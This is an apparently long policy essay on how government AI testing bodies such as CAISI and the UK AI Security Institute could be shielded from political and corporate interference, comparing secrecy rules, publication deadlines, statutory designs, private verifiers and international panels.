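A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI rescaled the results so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, which gives a model 400 points above the task's difficulty about a 91% chance. A single ability score is convenient, but it can hide that a model is much better at mathematics than at hacking. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks, which partly solves this problem.

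The comparison with American models has other weaknesses, most of which CAISI discloses:

- For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the outside filters that block dangerous requests. This shows which country's models are more capable, but not what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from them.
- For the safeguard tests, the American models had their filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and never tested Z.ai's online service, which might have had filters too. The result applies to someone who downloads the model, and perhaps not to a customer of the service.
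- Some benchmarks are private. On CAISI's own software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, whereas on a well-known public test the scores were 75.3% and 81.0%. CAISI has a good reason for keeping tests private, since models may have seen public ones in training, but outsiders can't check whether the private tasks suited American models better.

A week later, in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench instead of 21.4%. The difference could easily come from a change of settings, but it suggests that readers shouldn't make much of small gaps between scores. The assessment also reported that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed an average of 28.5 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, but the text didn't name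 those models.

On the whole, CAISI's results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 look fair. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results, used the settings Z.ai recommended, and adopted a Z.ai prompt for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5–10% lower. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 separately. It matched the model with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, as CAISI had, and with the slightly older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. The two institutes work together, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

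### The case for secrecy

Some results are dangerous to publish. If a report names the open-weight model that is best at cyberattacks and adds that it doesn't refuse to help, criminals can learn which model to download, and a developer such as Z.ai can't recall the copies. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, scientists may need questions based on classified designs, and even the scores could reveal which parts of the design the model got right. A foreign intelligence agency could also piece together dangerous information from details that are harmless on their own.

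Publication can also make future tests less reliable. A developer that knows how an institute measures cyber ability can train a model to do well on that measure without making the model any safer. A company might also be more willing to tell the government about a serious weakness if it trusted the government to keep it secret.

Secrecy can also give defenders time. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, to trusted organisations. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A government that had published a full account of the model's methods that spring might have reduced this advantage. Since the order of June 2026 was about this kind of model, it was reasonable for officials to pause and consider what to disclose.

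These arguments are strong for withholding prompts, working attacks and some scores, but much weaker for withholding whole reports. CAISI's own assessments show that scientists can describe a model's dangerous abilities without printing an attack. CAISI's decision to report on open-weight models also fits the security argument badly, because nobody can repair the copies of such a model, whereas the developer of a closed model can repair a weakness before the public reads about it. The best defence is that attackers could have tested the open-weight models themselves.

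Keeping the rules secret is harder still to justify. In August the White House declined to comment on whether it would release its testing framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Publishing the exact thresholds might help a developer evade them, but an attacker gains nothing from knowing which official decides, how long a review lasts or whether a company can appeal. Without this information, the public has to trust the officials, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests have made such trust hard to justify.

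CAISI still publishes its methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISI's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. CAISI issued the draft in November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Guidance like this helps outsiders judge a published test, but they still can't judge tests that aren't published.

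### Publishing part of a report

One answer to the security argument is to publish a summary and put the dangerous details in a classified annex. Britain similarly produces a classified assessment of national emergencies and a public version, the National Risk Register. For an AI model, the summary could name the model, list the subjects of the tests, grade each risk, and state how many results are in the annex, so that readers at least know how much was withheld.

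A summary can also mislead people who can't see the annex. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a public paper based on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper left out many of the estimate's caveats and didn't show which agencies disagreed. The scientists who write an AI assessment should therefore also write its summary, and someone outside the department with a security clearance should compare the two.

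Another option is to delay publication until a fixed date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A testing institute could give a developer the same period, and a minister who wanted longer would have to sign a statement with a new date. Having a deadline matters more than the length of the delay, because without one an official can keep a report unpublished by postponing it every month, without deciding to suppress it.

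If details must stay secret indefinitely, an inspector or a legislative committee with access to classified material can check whether the reasons for secrecy are genuine. The reviewer needs to be able to publish a conclusion without asking permission. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, sent the Prime Minister a report on Russian interference in October 2019. The Prime Minister had to clear it and didn't do so before the December election, so voters couldn't read it before voting. It was published the following July.

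### Official statistics and COVID-19 advice

British ministers have little control over the timing of official statistics, even though figures on unemployment or crime can embarrass them as much as an AI test can. Under a code of practice based on a 2007 law, statisticians decide when to publish. They normally announce the exact date at least four weeks ahead and release the figures at 9.30am. Ministers may see some figures up to 24 hours early to prepare a response. In July 2017 the Office for National Statistics ended this early access for its own figures, after concerns that people were trading on leaks.

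A calendar of publication dates helps most because everyone notices if a figure doesn't appear. AI developers don't release models on a regular schedule, so a testing institute couldn't set dates a year ahead, but it could announce when it starts testing a released model and promise a report within, say, 60 days. Its chief scientist would decide whether the work was ready. For an unreleased model, the 60 days could begin at launch to protect the developer's plans. The rule wouldn't help if ministers stopped the institute from starting a test, although the model's absence from a public list of completed tests would be obvious.

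During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the British government. The government at first kept the group's minutes and most of its members' names secret, partly to protect the members from lobbying. In April 2020, reporters found out that the Prime Minister's chief political adviser had attended SAGE meetings. In May the government published most of the names and then the minutes. It later released papers regularly, though it could hold them back while ministers were still considering a policy.

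That exception mattered in autumn 2020. On 21 September, SAGE put a short national lockdown first on a list of measures for ministers to consider. The government chose milder restrictions. The minutes came out on 12 October, a few hours after the Prime Minister had announced a new system of regional rules. Publication let people see that ministers had not followed the scientists' preferred course and ask why. Three weeks is fairly quick for a government, but infections were doubling within weeks, and critics of the policy had lacked their best evidence while the government was deciding.

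An AI institute could face the same problem if a ministry asked for advice on whether to buy a model. Ministers can reasonably ask for some private time to think. The institute could publish its advice on the day they announce their decision, or after a month if they haven't made one.

### The letter to Burnham and the committee's wait

UK AISI publishes much more about the newest models than CAISI does, though it too withholds some results. It has published a broad report on trends in AI capabilities, which its chief technology officer at the time called "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far", quoted in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But no law specifies what it must publish or when, and two episodes from autumn 2026 show how much these decisions depend on who wants the information.

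In the institute's four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated Sunday 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned about human control. They also wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. Burnham quoted the letter at Monday's meeting, and Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

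Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. His plans were under way before the letter arrived, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday and had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. This helps to explain why the letter came out so quickly, though it doesn't make the warning less honest. Burnham was free to keep the letter private, and the public may never learn of any others the institute has sent him about dangers he would rather not discuss.

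Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI that day, chairs the Commons business and trade committee. The Prime Minister could put the institute's advice before the public within a day, but the committee's inquiry had waited almost two months that summer without a reply to its request for a meeting. In a letter on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) pressed de Zoete for an answer by the 15th and copied in the AI minister.

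Parliament has a better arrangement with the National Audit Office, which examines how the government spends money. Departments can check the facts in a draft, but the head of the office reports to the House of Commons and decides what to include. If UK AISI had a similar duty to report to Parliament, a committee would get its warnings at the same time as the Prime Minister, including any that conflicted with a government announcement.

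## Which combinations of safeguards suit AI

An unwelcome finding has to pass all eight control points before the public can read it, so one weak safeguard can block it even if the others are strong. Suppose the finding has a 95% chance of passing each of seven control points, but only a 20% chance at the eighth, because a minister decides what to release. Its chance of reaching the public is then about 14%. Making one of the seven good safeguards perfect would raise this to 15%, while a release rule that gave the finding a 60% chance at the eighth would raise it to 42%. These invented figures probably overstate the finding's chances, since they treat the control points as independent. An official who fails to change a text may try to delay the report or cut the budget instead.

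Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had a balanced board but no protection for its budget. The five scientists who wrote the Energy Department's 2025 climate report controlled their own text, but the Energy Secretary had hand-picked them. Most current proposals for AI also strengthen a few control points and leave the others unchanged.

### A British regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety on 18 November 2026. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, check companies' safety claims independently or halt a release. The committee's recommendations don't bind ministers. It wants a regulator separate from UK AISI but would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which answers to Parliament.

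ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make UK AISI the regulator, within the science ministry, which the government has since abolished. This would keep the few skilled testers in one body, and the people who found a hazard could order the company to fix it. But the institute would be embarrassed if its own tests later found problems with a model it had approved. Companies might also tell it less if it could fine them.

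The United States separates investigating air crashes from regulating aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but can't order an airline or a regulator to do anything. In 1975 Congress took it out of the Transportation Department, whose regulators it often had to criticise. The department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. A British AI regulator could have the same duty to answer UK AISI. That would make the institute's warnings hard to ignore, but would not give it any power over companies.

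None of the committee's ten headings covers UK AISI's independence from ministers. A powerful new regulator could therefore still get its evidence from an institute that the Prime Minister's office houses and can reorganise.

The government has begun to seek some powers for itself. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim, to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more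 of them, with regulations to follow. Both accounts may be right, since a government can draft a broad clause for a narrow purpose. But if ministers choose whom to inspect, they could investigate a foreign company and spare one they have funded.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. One is that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript Byrne published. In the transcript, Burnham doesn't say who would choose or pay them.

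A regulator designed around frontier models would also miss many of the harms that concern other parts of Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that no single body coordinates AI regulation, so some people harmed by AI will get no redress. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action, neither of which UK AISI's remit covers.

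### Two American bills

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the American testing centre a basis in law. Transformer reported that the House Science Committee marked up the bill in late June 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would keep the centre inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and the law would expire five years after it passed.

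The bill would improve the centre's position by giving its director a role in any White House process on AI policy and the power to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials would then find it harder to bypass the centre as they did in June 2026. The director, rather than the White House, would also decide whether to publish an evaluation.

That second improvement, the right to publish, is worth much less without protection from dismissal, which the bill does not give the director. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a suitably experienced person as director. The bill sets no fixed term and no grounds for removal, so a director who published an embarrassing result could be dismissed the next day.

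Companies would also gain a veto, because the centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. No American government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These promises would encourage developers to be frank. But it is unclear from the text whether a test result counts as the company's information when the company supplied the model, and a developer with a bad result would probably argue that it does.

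The draft Great American AI Act is more ambitious. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion in June 2026. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, over six times its present budget, and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private organisations to audit frontier developers twice a year, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Transformer reported that summer that this provision had all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress, and that its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

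Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, because Commerce exists to promote growth. Moving it to the Energy or Defense Department would replace that conflict of interest with a different one. Energy has supercomputers and experience with secret work, but it is also building an AI platform with private companies, and Defense buys AI.

### Licensed private verifiers

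Several American legislatures have taken an interest in independent verification organisations, private bodies that would be licensed to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe how one could work. Before testing, the verifier writes down its question, the version of the system it will test and the evidence it needs. A supervisory body checks that the request for evidence is proportionate, and an arbitrator settles any dispute with the company. If the company still withholds evidence, the verifier can report that the evidence is insufficient, so the company can't pass by hiding a weakness.

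The company and the supervisory body would receive the full report. The public would get a shorter statement covering what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limits. Each result would apply only to a particular version and use of a model. For example, a model might need no outside check to draft emails but would need one before an employer used it to screen job applicants.

Connecticut set up a pilot in May 2026 with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. Virginia has only ordered a study. At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would make audits compulsory for the largest developers.

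Private verifiers would be further from ministers than a government laboratory is, but the government could still withdraw their licences. Both federal proposals would give that power to the Commerce Department. If a company could choose its verifier, Connecticut's legal benefit would give it another reason to pick a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues add that many AI evaluators share friends, professional networks and assumptions with company staff. Assigning verifiers at random would not help much if they all overlooked the same danger.

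Companies may also control the published version. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those cuts may have been justified, but a reader can't tell.

A more basic objection is that a licence may suggest more certainty than any test can provide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes UK AISI's statement that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. A verifier can honestly report that it found no serious weakness in three weeks, but customers may read this as a guarantee of safety.

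### Plans for international assessment

In 2024 Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued for several complementary international reports instead of a single one. A UN process could give many countries a voice, while a smaller independent group examined advanced AI in more depth. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly fit this description. Having two bodies protects a finding only if they are separate, so that a government that weakens one still has to deal with the other. These two are less separate than they appear, because Bengio leads both.

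The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offered a more elaborate plan before the UN Panel existed. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts to write an annual report and a council of 40 governments to approve it. The Secretary-General would nominate the experts, the council would approve them, and any government could add a dissenting footnote.

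The plan requires a two-thirds vote to amend or approve the report. On a council of 40 that means 27 votes, so 14 governments could block a report but not rewrite it. The plan partly deals with this by letting working groups publish preliminary reports every six months without the council's consent, so blocking the annual report would be embarrassing but would not hide much. The General Assembly chose a different design in August 2025, in which governments don't approve the findings. That protects the text better, though Morse and colleagues would reply that governments more readily promote and use a report they had some say in.

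Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University proposed five reforms in their article criticising the UN Panel's first report. They say the panel itself should publish its methods, open up its deliberations and make disagreement visible. They leave it to governments and the UN Secretariat to manage interests and funding, and to separate the panel structurally from donors and the secretariat. These reforms would improve several control points, but none would give the panel the right to see a model. They would also add paperwork for unpaid members.

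Scholefield and colleagues go much further, proposing a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development. This would give the institutes real power, but most of them belong to governments that want their own AI industries to succeed. A pause would also have such serious consequences that testers might hesitate to report a result that would trigger one.

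### A hazard in a model the government paid for

Suppose a government has invested £400 million in a domestic AI company. Five weeks before the company launches a new model, testers find that the model guided an untrained user through disabling a chemical plant's safety controls in 18 of 40 simulated attempts. Fixing this would take three months. The minister responsible for the investment is due to speak at the launch.

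Officials would have an honest reason to hesitate. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model can pass a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous in practice. Real plants have guards and locked doors, which the simulation may have left out. An official could ask for a more realistic test, but the launch would be over before the testers finished it.

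Three kinds of assessor might handle this result. The first is a unit inside the commerce ministry. It has an annual budget and can examine models only if developers volunteer access, and the minister can dismiss its head. The second is a statutory body outside any ministry that promotes AI. An independent board appoints its head, whom a tribunal can remove only for misconduct. The body has a five-year budget, a legal right of access to models and a duty to publish within 90 days. The third is an international panel of 40 scientists who serve fixed terms. It is funded by voluntary donations and has full control of its text, but it has no laboratory and no right to see models.

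| Control point | Unit in the commerce ministry | Statutory body | International panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The minister can delay the finding by asking for more tests | Only the legislature can intervene, by changing the law | The host organisation can delay it by moving staff to other work |
| Questions | The minister can stop it by taking the model off the test list | Ministers can delay it with urgent requests, but can't cancel a test | Nobody outside the panel can stop it |
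| Selection | The minister can alter later findings by appointing a milder head | The appointments board can alter later findings by its choice of head | Governments can alter later findings when they appoint new members |
| Dismissal | The minister can stop it by removing the head | Ministers can delay it by alleging misconduct, but a tribunal decides | No single government can remove a member |
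| Money | The minister can delay or stop it by moving the budget | The legislature can stop later work when the five years end | A donor can delay it by ending its payments |
| Evidence | The company can stop it by withdrawing the model | The company can delay it in court | The company or the government can stop it by not sharing the test |
| Text | The minister can alter it | The company and ministers can comment, but can't alter it | Members with ties to the company or government can soften it |
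| Release | The minister can delay or stop it | A security reviewer can remove technical details, but not the conclusion | Nobody outside the panel can stop it |

In the commerce ministry, the minister who made the investment can interfere at seven of the eight control points, and the company can interfere at the other. Protecting the unit's text alone would achieve almost nothing, because the minister could still cancel the test or dismiss the unit's head. The arrangement's one advantage is that a minister who controls £400 million of the company's money, if willing, might persuade it to postpone the launch that afternoon without telling criminals what to look for.

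The international panel is well protected once it has the finding, but it may never hear of the 18 successful attempts. If the result leaked, the panel could not repeat the test.

The statutory body does best overall, although its publishing rule could let the report come out too late. The launch is 35 days away and the report may take 90, so the public could use the model for 55 days before reading about the hazard. The body therefore needs a duty to warn the regulator as soon as it confirms a serious result, and to publish a short notice at launch if the company hasn't repaired the model. Even then, only the regulator could stop the launch. A government with a large majority could change the law, but it would have to do so in public and probably couldn't finish within five weeks.

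### What AI makes difficult

An assessor that keeps its distance from companies and ministers may lose access to the models it is supposed to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. They also suggest that it should help British AI testing and auditing firms become trusted suppliers and win government contracts. This could make the institute less dependent on early access to American models, but would give it an industry to promote. If one of those firms approved a model that UK AISI thought unsafe, the institute would have a reason to keep quiet. It could share its testing software, which other countries' institutes already use, without helping to sell anyone's services.

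Openness conflicts with security most sharply when a report describes how to misuse a model. In the chemical plant case, the prompts and the sequence of commands need to stay secret, perhaps for years, but the fact that safeguards failed in 18 of 40 attempts does not. A company can reasonably ask an assessor to withhold an attack method, but H.R. 9363 would give the company a say over everything it had supplied. A reviewer with a security clearance and no stake in the company would be a better judge of what to remove.

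Careful procedure can also take longer than a model stays current. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, so an audit every six months could miss a whole version. Laws also go out of date quickly. Scholefield and colleagues describe treaty proposals that would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. That is a 10,000-fold range, and better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computation can produce. H.R. 9363 sensibly sets no numerical threshold. Its director would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers and could update it later. However, someone who can rewrite the definition can also use it to exclude a favoured company's model.

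Experts often have industry ties, and strict rules may exclude the wrong people. The Oxford plan would bar anyone now working for a company or a government from its expert committee, but not former employees. It would therefore exclude UK AISI's current testers but admit someone who had left an AI company the previous month and might still own shares in it. A waiting period and a requirement to sell shares would be fairer.

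Ties also matter at organisations that only fund research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in a letter of 4 September to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asked the AI minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to develop some of its research with ARIA. If that happened while Clifford held both posts, an institute that tests Anthropic's models would be working with an agency whose chair lobbied for the company. Recusal is a weak remedy for a chair, who would have to step back from so much of the agency's work.

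### Matching the design to the work

An international panel that controls its own text is probably the best choice for research synthesis. Synthesis mainly needs published papers, and readers abroad have more reason to trust authors from many countries. Two panels are better than one if they have different leaders, secretariats and donors. They should concentrate on questions that will outlast any single model, such as how well laboratory tests predict real accidents. The best argument against this choice is that governments can praise such a report and then ignore it. Having governments approve the text line by line might make it harder to ignore, but an AI report that compares companies and countries could lose too much.

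Model testing suits a statutory national body with legal access to models, multi-year funding and a duty to publish. An international panel could not easily handle classified attack methods or test a model two weeks before launch. However, legal powers can spoil cooperation, and a foreign developer could respond by not selling its model in that country. Britain is more exposed to this risk than the United States or the EU because its market is smaller. It should therefore keep voluntary agreements for early testing and use legal powers when a company refuses or after an incident.

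The United States has a further reason to separate testing from regulation. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can probably do less to protect officials who use legal power against private companies from dismissal. If a regulator obtained the model and passed it to a separate testing body, that body would hold no such power, so Congress might be able to protect its head, though the courts have not decided this. The president could still cut off the testers' supply of models by dismissing the regulator, so the testers would also need their own voluntary agreements with developers.

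For advice to regulators, the EU's standing panel is the best starting point, because its members can issue alerts without being asked. They should also be able to publish those alerts. If the regulator had to answer within 30 days, the panel could publish the alert and the answer together, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Regulators may share less with advisers who can go public, but they would still have to share a good deal, because the panel could publish a complaint that it lacked the information to advise. The greater danger is a false alarm that drives customers away from an innocent company, so an alert should need the support of several members and include the company's reply.

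A government that can make only one reform should first find the control point where its current assessor is weakest. A right to publish would do little to protect CAISI's independence until its head had some protection from dismissal. UK AISI already has influence and a fairly secure budget, so a legal duty to publish would probably help it more than extra money would.

### Military and intelligence systems

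The hardest case is a government's assessment of its own secret systems. The government then commissions the assessment, develops and uses the system, and can classify the result. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. H.R. 9363 would let its director assess any AI system that seemed relevant and arrange classified tests with developers, but it would not oblige the Defense Department to hand over a system.

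Suppose an air force wants AI to identify targets for its drones. In tests, the system mistakes ambulances for military trucks in 6 of 200 cases, mostly at dusk. The officers in charge may think it does better than a tired human crew would, and they could be right. But they have spent years on the programme, their promotions may depend on it, and no outsider can ask how a human crew did at dusk.

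The testing of conventional weapons offers a partial model. In 1983 Congress created a director of operational testing inside the Defense Department, with staff who can see secret programmes. The director reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary, and a major weapon normally can't go into full production until the director has submitted that report. In 1985 the Secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had cost about $1.8 billion, after the new office had reviewed its poor test results. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 46, which left the director's right to report to Congress intact but reduced the staff available to evaluate weapons.

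British intelligence agencies have a different kind of outside inspector, a senior judge called the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who can examine how they intercept messages and store data. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled some data unlawfully. Secrecy didn't prevent this unwelcome finding, but the public learned the details only because the campaign group Liberty had taken the government to court.

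An assessor of secret AI systems could combine these safeguards. Its staff would hold security clearances but work for a body outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies, with a budget that the defence minister couldn't cut. They would examine a system before its first use and again after any major update. Their report would go on the same day to the minister and to a legislative committee with access to secrets, so that neither could deny having seen it.

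An annual public statement could still report, for example, that the assessor examined 11 systems, that three failed, and that commanders were using one of those three anyway. This would reveal very little to an enemy, since it names no system and describes no weakness. If the assessor examined only one or two systems a year, even these figures could reveal too much, and it might have to combine several years of results.

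Military commanders have a strong objection to giving such an assessor a veto. An air defence system that misses one missile in ten may be unacceptable in peacetime but worth using when a city is under attack. The assessor should therefore report the failure rate and leave the decision to the minister, who would sign a record of the reasons. That record would matter most if the system later killed civilians and the minister claimed that nobody had known about the fault.

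Even a good assessor might come to share the outlook of the people it inspects, since it could discuss its work with almost no one else. Limited terms and occasional repeat tests by a second security-cleared team would help. An allied government's testers could form that second team, although few governments would show even a close ally the weaknesses of their best weapons.
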